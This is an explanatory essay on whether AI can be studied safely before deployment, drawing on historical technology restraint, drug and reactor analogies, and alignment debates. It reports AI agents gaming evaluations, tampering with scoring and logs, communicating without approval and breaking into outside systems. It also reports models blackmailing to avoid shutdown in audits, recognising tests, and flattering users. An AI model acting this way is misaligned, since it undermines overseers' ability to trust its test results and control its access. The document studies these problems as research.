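AI Impacts examined three cases in detail, and its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each. For geoengineering, the estimate is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. For Covid-19 challenge trials, it is $1 trillion to $10 trillion in total and between 100,000 and a million lives. For nuclear power in the countries that blocked it, it is $1 billion to $10 billion a year, not counting the deaths from coal smoke. The page also lists possible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, including airships, fracking and nanotechnology.

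Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, said that his list of delayed or abandoned technologies had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more investigation. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radioactive dust as a weapon. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas concludes that people have held back more often than contemporaries expected or a theory of pure self-interest would predict.

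Several of Maas's examples look weaker on inspection. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, which is not restraint, though Maas lists it as a delay rather than a deliberate choice. He attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to drivers who saw petrol engines as more masculine, but batteries were heavy, slow to charge and good for only short trips. The supposed 250-year ban on firearms in Japan was closer to a system of licences, and villagers kept many guns throughout. In the 1960s the US military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but lost interest because communications satellites worked better.

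Maas is aware of this problem and thinks the opposite mistake is more common. People remember the weapons that states built, while plans that a committee rejected get little mention, and their records may be lost. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, when its leaders actually dropped it out of fear or because of a treaty. Maas is probably right that the record misses many cases. But a longer list would still not show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of tempting and dangerous technologies that people went on to build. Maas looked for examples of restraint, and he would have found some whether restraint is common or rare.

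The figures from AI Impacts have another weakness, which AI Impacts considers the main reason for doubt. A government or company is tempted only by the share of the world's benefit that it can collect. For geoengineering, AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the gain to the world. Coastal cities could instead build sea walls for the same money or less, and oil companies would risk a backlash in their most important markets. A country that gives up $10 billion a year to avoid a quarrel with its neighbours is showing ordinary prudence. The challenge trials are a better example of a real temptation, because Pfizer and Moderna did stand to earn billions from an earlier vaccine. However, the two-month estimate for them is the least certain of all.

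### When restraint lasted

Restraint has lasted longest when nobody expected to make much money soon, or when something else met most of the need. For example, parents can choose among embryos without editing them, and chemists can make mirror drugs without a mirror cell. Recombinant DNA had no such substitute. Boyer and his partner founded Genentech two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, and within a few years companies and patients had strong reasons to want the remaining restrictions lifted. Maas likewise finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the work, and when the public disliked the idea.

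Restraint was also easier when few people could do the work and they needed their colleagues' approval. Biologists in 1974 depended on the same journals and the same main funder, so a letter signed by eleven of them was enough to stop work in a field. AI Impacts concludes that scientists have particularly high leverage at this early stage. The same leverage allows one respected scientist to end a taboo, as Crutzen did with a single essay.

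A limit on a technology has to be clear, and someone has to be able to punish those who break it. He Jiankui had plainly broken one, so other scientists condemned him within days and a court could convict him. States are much harder to punish. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This weakens Aguirre's example of advanced bioweapons, since at least one great power did pursue them, and the treaty's other members could not be sure of it for about twenty years.

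Finally, most of these norms could be broken occasionally and still prevent most of the harm they were meant to prevent. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and a few balloons of sulphur dioxide make no measurable difference to the climate. But a single escaped strain of mirror bacteria might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the norm against making them would have to hold every time. That norm is still untested, because nobody has yet been able to make them.

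## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

People who cite medicines, reactors or gene splicing as a model for AI are arguing from analogy. They reason that caution worked for one technology, AI resembles it, and so caution should work for AI. The argument is only as good as the resemblance in features that bear on the conclusion. Drug companies reason the same way when they test a molecule on animals. A rat is a useful stand-in for a person if its body handles the drug as a human body would. But pregnant rats can take large doses of thalidomide, which causes birth defects in humans, and still bear mostly normal young. Rats differ from humans in the one respect that matters for that drug, and nobody could have seen the difference by looking at them.

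The philosopher Mary Hesse added that in any analogy, nobody yet knows whether the two things share certain features. Researchers know a good deal about how today's chatbots resemble medicines and how they differ. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so almost every feature of its comparison with medicines is still unchecked.

### Six features compared

| Feature | Medicines | Reactors | Aircraft | Engineered organisms | Advanced AI |
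|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A disease and a dose | Heat and power | Transport | Usually | None, for general-purpose models |
| Measurable harm | Mostly, in trials | Partly, by calculation and testing of parts | Mostly, in test flights | Partly, in sealed laboratories | In narrow products, but not for catastrophes |
| What the danger grows with | Number of patients | Number of plants | Number of flights | One escaped strain could be enough | Number of users, or possibly one system |
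| Copying | Needs a factory | Takes years | Needs a factory | Copies itself | As easy as copying a file |
| Visibility of facilities | Moderate | High | High | Low | Buildings visible, their purpose less so |
| Reacts to being tested | No | No | No | Can evolve, but can't recognise a test | Some models do |

The FDA can accept a poisonous cancer drug because it knows who will take it and what they stand to gain. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the same output can be harmless or criminal depending on who asked for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. Only the sender knows whether the email is an advertisement or part of a fraud. Drug regulators assume that they can find the danger by examining a product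 and its intended use, but that assumption fails for misuse of AI. This matters less for superintelligence, because a system that would escape control whatever anyone asked of it would be equally dangerous with or without a defined use.

Regulators also assume that a test predicts what will happen in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool from the software company Epic, meant to warn doctors of sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that a doctor had already spotted.

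Researchers could expose that error by counting patients, but they can't count cases of a catastrophe that has never happened. The arithmetic of the vaccine trials doesn't help much, because it assumes that later users resemble the people in the trial. A hundred million harmless conversations with one model put an upper limit on how often that model is likely to do harm in similar conversations, but they provide very little evidence about a successor with abilities the first model never had.

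AI Impacts points out that the danger of most past technologies grew with the number of units. For example, someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five large ones have melted down severely (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), and none caused a global catastrophe. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a licensing regime that made accidents equally rare would not be enough to keep people safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each such system had an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. After 50 systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Mirror bacteria are a closer comparison than reactors in this respect, provided that one AI system can do so much harm.

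Drug regulators can approve a product on incomplete evidence partly because they can withdraw it later. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, but once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a regulator could not withdraw the model. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Models that stay on a company's own servers are easier to withdraw than any drug, because the company can change them or switch them off for every user within hours.

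Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because reactors are hard to hide and bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, although Scher and colleagues base their treaty on the idea that advanced chips could be one. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide, so the main difficulty is learning what their computers are doing.

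The last difference is that an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a drug doesn't change its behaviour because it is in a trial. Other machines can be designed to do this. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced the fumes during it, and researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, though they regard it as an engineering problem. If a model can detect a test, a good result is weaker evidence, and repeating the same test many times adds little.

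These differences affect the case for long study before deployment in opposite ways. If one system could be enough to cause serious harm, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, the case for finishing the study before anyone builds the system is stronger. But if the system has no fixed use and may react to its tests, there is less reason to trust that a study modelled on drug trials would find the danger.

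### When the first failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the most important difference is whether people can recover from failure. Builders of boilers, aircraft and reactors learned by failing and trying again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure with superintelligence may leave nobody to try again.

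Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI much more capable than people could kill or permanently overpower everyone if it acted against them. Developers would not survive a failed test of their safeguards on such a system, so they have to test on weaker ones. But a weaker system has no realistic chance of winning a conflict with humans. This difference matters because engineers often find that a design that passed every test fails when conditions change. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the first superintelligence to go wrong unless its makers understand it far better than anyone understands AI now.

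Yudkowsky often compares advanced AI to space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought that propellant had most likely leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe prepared to fire its engine. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and had tested this one on the ground, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space.

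Engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to maintain its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and no later correction could reach the lander. AI developers similarly plan to correct a misbehaving system by retraining it or switching it off, but those methods work only as long as the system hasn't disabled them.

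A powerful AI system may also have reasons to behave well that disappear later. Repaying a ten-dollar loan is poor evidence that someone can be trusted with a billion dollars, because a patient thief would repay the small loan to get the larger one.

Yudkowsky thinks experiments on weak AI teach a lot, but not enough, and complains that critics often misread him as saying they teach nothing. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, is more hopeful. He expects researchers to learn a great deal about alignment by trial and error before any failure could be final. Models improve in steps, and a model will probably try to deceive people before it can do so well, so researchers may catch clumsy attempts and learn how to prevent better ones. Carlsmith likewise stresses that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, including failed attempts by AI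 to seize power. Many failures would not involve seizing power. For example, a model that cheats on its tasks can do harm without stopping anyone from correcting it.

A long series of small failures is useful only if its lessons still apply to stronger systems. Some problems may not appear until a model is capable enough to have new options. Training a model whenever someone catches it deceiving people might make it honest, or might teach it to deceive only when nobody will notice.

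Improving in steps also helps only if people can learn and rebuild between the steps. France built the Maginot Line of forts in the 1930s, based on its experience of the First World War. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which French generals had expected to slow an invader for longer. The German divisions crossed one after another, too quickly for France to extend its forts between arrivals.

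Even so, the fact that a failure would be irreversible shows how much is at stake, but not how likely failure is. Each side in a war for survival may have only one try, and one of them usually wins. The physicists of 1945 took a risk that nobody could have reversed, and their calculations turned out to be right. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate reason to expect failure, and their main one is that people understand the inside of an AI model much less well than NASA understood its probes. That is true of present models, but further research could change it. They and Christiano disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, and no experiment available today can settle that.

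The argument does not fully support a long wait either. Yudkowsky has written that people with unlimited retries would take about a hundred years to work out which ideas succeed. He also thinks that having only one critical try would be extremely dangerous even with unlimited time. A study period would give researchers more time, but it would not let them repeat the critical try.

### The case that society will learn as it goes

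Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such moment is coming. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can make a breakthrough much faster than a hospital or a court can reorganise itself around it. If they are right, putting AI to full use will take decades, so society will have that long to study it even if nobody orders a wait.

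Electricity is their main example. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND paper, traces the same history from electric motors in the factories of the 1880s and 1890s to faster productivity growth in the 1920s. Early adopters replaced a steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else. The large gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings so that each machine could stand where it was needed. Similarly, American businesses bought computers in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity surged only in the late 1990s.

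Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's risks come from deployment, so slow deployment gives people time to notice trouble. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. They also think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI, because accidents do most of their damage locally, which gives governments a reason to prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

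Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations soon removed most of the doubt. This is a good argument for studying the risk of misalignment, but it doesn't follow that everyone should stop building AI in the meantime. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that "normal" does not mean predictable. They expect surprises and want institutions that can cope with them.

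Economic data up to 2026 mostly fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow change. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American economic growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5% and that pay and employment have risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Sytsma found that extra equipment and software added about 0.3 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the 2010s and about 0.9 since 2023, while the measure closest to real gains in efficiency improved only modestly. Companies are clearly spending heavily on AI, but the benefit to the wider economy is harder to see.

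This evidence is weaker than it looks. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job. They also measure output and employment, which reflect AI use only indirectly. The best figure on AI use in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to AI use in 2026.

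Critics also question whether the older technologies are the right comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that when machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that needed brains, and asks what they would turn to if machines replaced brains too. These objections concern the future, so labour statistics from 2026 can't refute them.

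AI companies are an exception to slow adoption. Amodei says models now write most of the code there, and the users are programmers who already understand the tool and don't need permission to reorganise their work. If fast adoption in this industry speeds up the next generation of models, slow adoption in hospitals won't delay those models.

Kapoor and Narayanan limit the diffusion argument in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, writing that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They rely instead on resilience, which means strengthening computer systems, laboratories and other targets so they can withstand attacks and recover. The same limit applies to an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes, because it needs access to a network rather than a reorganised economy. Slow adoption is therefore a good answer to fears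 of sudden mass unemployment but a weaker answer to the fear of irreversible failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer to that fear is that nobody would give a system dangerous access before it had proved reliable, but in 2026 some systems got such access without being given it.

### Harm before release

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself) had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. About a week later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

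OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI later reported that a research model used only inside the company had played the largest part in this.

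OpenAI and Hugging Face found no sign of malice. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical review thought they had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, carried out an independent investigation, and its findings are less reassuring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents communicated without approval, although each was supposed to be working in isolation.

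Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the chief executive of Hugging Face asks OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. Both proposals resemble the investigation of air crashes.

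The incidents partly support the view that people learn from small failures. The damage was limited, the victim noticed, and investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The company did not learn from these small failures in time. This is an ordinary human lapse, much like those of the steamboat owners, and any plan that relies on learning step by step has to allow for such lapses.

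The evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is also mixed. As they would predict, the agents pursued a goal that nobody intended, cooperated without permission and interfered with the test. However, the agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they were trying to take power or avoid being switched off. A sceptic can reasonably say that OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a badly secured environment and should build a more secure one.

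On either reading, safety rules should begin before release. No customer had the research model, and OpenAI's staff were still testing it, so even a rule on internal deployment might have come too late. AI Impacts had warned in about 2023 that the line between testing and deployment was unclear for AI. Biologists have known a similar problem for longer, since laboratory work can be dangerous even when nobody is selling or releasing anything. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, fell ill in 1978 while working in a building in Birmingham that housed a smallpox laboratory.

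The rules that followed Asilomar are therefore the closest of the older precedents, since they governed experiments instead of products. An AI regulator could likewise demand stronger barriers for more dangerous work, for example by requiring developers to test the most capable agents on computers with no physical connection to the outside. It could not easily copy the biologists' use of weakened bacteria, because developers run these tests to find out how capable a model is, and a weakened model would not show that.

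During a long study period, researchers limited to weaker AI systems couldn't be sure that what they learned would apply to powerful ones. But building and running powerful systems to study them could cause the accident that the wait was supposed to prevent.

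## What study could teach and how long it might take

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for anyone who wants to study a technology before people use it. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could still have altered almost anything about it, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol.

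Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help, but *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he didn't consider the dilemma hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy replies that this flexibility is expensive, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. A careful official in 1908 could not have budgeted for air-quality monitors, because he had no reason to think he would need them.

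Croy thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An engineer in 1990 could have said a lot about a future with electric cars, because electric cars would have the same roads and drivers as petrol cars. People can study a system before it exists to the extent that it resembles existing things. If a superintelligence turns out to be a more capable version of today's models, researchers are in roughly the same position as that engineer. If it works in some new way, they are in the position of someone in 1908, and extra years of study at that stage would add little.

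*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording suggests. Regulators often coped with a new technology if it caused harm in a familiar way, for example by releasing a known pollutant. They had far more trouble when it caused harm in a new way, as CFCs did to ozone, or when people had grouped many different things under one name. The article puts AI in that last group. It also discusses research that might itself cause a catastrophe, such as early gene splicing and high-energy particle collisions. Nobody could measure those dangers well, but public funders and a small circle of scientists closely controlled the work. The dangers of advanced AI are just as hard to measure, and control is weaker because private companies with customers and rivals do most of the leading research.

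Early study can also focus on the wrong question. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes that people who debated the ethics of driverless cars early on asked how a car should choose between lives in an unavoidable crash. Cruise lost its permits over an accident that involved no such choice, because the car had not detected that a woman was underneath it. Even good findings may come too late to be useful, because lawmakers move more slowly than engineers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the "pacing problem".

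### Learning from each model in turn

Iterative deployment is close to Collingridge's advice, because a developer can correct each model's faults before releasing a stronger one.

OpenAI adopted the approach after trying a more cautious one. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had once pictured AGI arriving in a single leap, which would justify great caution with modest systems. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and tries to make each system safe by learning from the previous one.

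In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests, but none of them measured flattery. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A longer study period might have revealed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

By September 2026 OpenAI sounded less sure of the method. It called for "extreme caution", said it would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and expected that progress could continue at its current pace until AI systems largely drove their own development. If that happened, developers would have less and less time to learn from one model before the next arrived.

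The best evidence that iteration has worked so far comes from Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he describes automated audits in which one AI model puts another in a tempting situation, such as being able to prevent its own imminent shutdown by harming people. A third model judges the tested model's behaviour. Over six months in 2025, each new Claude model did better than the last. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero in these tests after the team added some fairly simple training data. Results like these have changed some minds. David Dalrymple of the British government's research agency ARIA lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

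Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what present models produce, and he does not claim that the problem is solved. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that the hard part begins with models smarter than the people checking them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes. Six months after Leike wrote, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, so a score near zero on one kind of misbehaviour is weak evidence about other kinds.

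Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different conclusion from the same models. AI companies used to say that nobody could solve alignment without advanced systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that the companies now have such systems, and that these contain enough to keep researchers busy "for decades". For example, nobody has established exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users in early 2023.

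This is a good answer to anyone who says developers must build stronger models to give researchers something to study. It also greatly weakens Amodei's complaint about the 2023 pause, since the models of 2026 can plan and deceive. But even if existing models offer decades of work, that work may not make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the current way of building AI is a dead end for alignment, so on their view, fully understanding today's models might mainly show that developers should start again with different methods.

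### Models that notice a test

A longer study period doesn't automatically solve evaluation awareness, the tendency of some models to recognise when they are being tested. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, and invented scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with a generic name or evidence of a crime that is too easy to find in an inbox.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations of both kinds. Given one randomly chosen conversation of each kind, a model that was guessing would rate the test as more likely to be a test half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 83% of the time, and the human comparison group 92%. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of its automated audits. It probably noticed more often than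 that, since a model may notice without mentioning it. The figures for both models are about a year old, and stronger models may well do better.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 2% of tests (10% of the 20% it fails to recognise).

Researchers have some ways round this. They can build tests from real conversations, or find and suppress signs inside the model that it suspects a test. Leike reports that Anthropic found training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and that the model was less aware and better behaved after the team removed the data. He concludes that evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement he describes, though he can't speak for other companies' models. That judgement is plausible for models whose reasoning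 people can still follow, but it would be harder to make about a model that hid its suspicions well. Monitoring real use of such a model would be more informative than further tests. This favours iterative deployment, provided that people can survive the first serious failure.

### How hard the problem might be

How long a wait should last depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree enormously about that. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is the question, open in mathematics since 1971, of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.

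*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns Olah's idea into a list of the methods that would be enough at each level. At the easy end, developers only need to reward good answers and penalise bad ones. In the middle, they need AI systems to help them check other AI systems, and tools for reading a model's internal workings. At level seven, they have to experiment on systems that could cause a catastrophe but that they can still contain. At level eight, such experiments are too dangerous and only theory can help. Levels nine and ten require replacing current AI methods or have no solution. The staff and rules a study period needs would therefore depend on the level, and nobody knows which level is correct.

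In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he would rate alignment as trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine. But he expects harder problems, and thinks nobody has ruled out one as hard as the Apollo programme.

In a 2026 post on an alignment forum, a researcher who has followed the field since 2009 tried to estimate the scale of the work in person-years. A person-year is one person working full-time for a year.

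| Effort | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far | 55 years, unsolved |
| AI safety | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | 25 years |

He guessed that AI safety was about 10% complete, or perhaps 20% if the routine work is excluded. He also guessed that the whole job was probably larger than making steam engines safe and smaller than the Apollo program.

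These figures are weak evidence. The researcher got them by asking language models, mainly Claude and ChatGPT, for rough estimates. When he asked both to research how much work people had already done on AI safety, Claude's estimate was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000. The ranges don't overlap, and he could not find out why. The comparison is also uneven, because the steam figure counts only safety work while the rocket figure counts everything. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the steam total, and although they saved many lives, most of them were applying knowledge that others had gained. The table is useful mainly for showing that Apollo took more than a hundred times as much work as steam safety. Someone unsure which of the two alignment resembles therefore can't usefully say whether the wait should be five years or fifty.

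Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of years matters less than the chance to test ideas and try again. Their figure of a hundred years assumes unlimited retries. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* they write that even with three hundred years, but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, people would "very likely" settle on a wrong theory. They give the example of astronomy, where scholars believed for more than a thousand years that the Sun went round the Earth, and changed their minds only after Galileo used a telescope to see moons circling Jupiter.

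The example supports their argument less than they suggest. Galileo corrected the error with a better instrument, without needing a disaster. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might correct errors about AI in the same way. But Galileo could observe Jupiter, while there is no superintelligence to examine. The leaded petrol inquiry of 1926 is a closer case of experts settling on a wrong answer. Better measurement reopened that question about forty years later.

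Yudkowsky also took a gloomier view in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands* (2023), where he wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough, because academic institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. He would first want to make people more intelligent. If he is right, a twenty-year moratorium could not solve alignment by itself, and its main use would be to keep everyone alive while researchers looked for a way to enhance human intelligence.

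### Work that more people can speed up

Person-years also don't measure how many calendar years the work takes. Ten inspectors can examine ten boilers at once, but a proof can't be divided among ten mathematicians if every step depends on the one before. The P versus NP problem has taken no more person-years than steam safety did, and it is still unsolved after 55 years.

Suppose a research programme would take the present workforce 20 years, and 5 of those years are steps that must be done in sequence. With ten times as many people, the other 15 years shrink to 1.5, and the programme takes 6.5 years. With a hundred times as many, it takes 5.15. The first expansion saves 13.5 years, while the second saves only about 16 months more and is far more expensive. Computer scientists call this limit on the gains from adding workers Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to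 computers with many processors.

Separate teams can divide up a lot of alignment work. They can audit a model in thousands of situations, repeat one another's experiments or examine different parts of the same network. Other work has to be done in order. Researchers can't learn how a fix holds up in a stronger model until somebody has trained that model, and testing whether good behaviour lasts through a year of use takes at least a year. New theories usually build on earlier ones, and other scientists need time to check them for mistakes.

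AI could also speed up some of the steps that must happen in order, because a model can think faster than a person and run as many copies at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Most alignment research is done on computers, so it should gain more than drug development. But the paper warns that people's own thinking would not speed up. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. That is a serious limit if people are to understand and check the results before relying on them.

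### AI systems as alignment researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which aimed to work out how to align superintelligence in four years. As AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains, the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and then have it do the rest of the research. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike pursues much the same plan at Anthropic. He argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

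Anthropic has begun to test parts of this. In a study it announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. Later, in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gave agents ten known faults to correct, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

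Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time. An agent read the published research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent spent about half an hour training a small model. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

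A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close three-quarters of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and a method had to improve all of them or its overall score was zero. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

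Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the people 20%. However, Anthropic says that the best agent method did only 20% better than the best human one, so the strongest researcher came much closer than the average suggests. The contest was also uneven, because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

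The most relevant result for Leike's plan came from a smaller experiment in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours trying to correct a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

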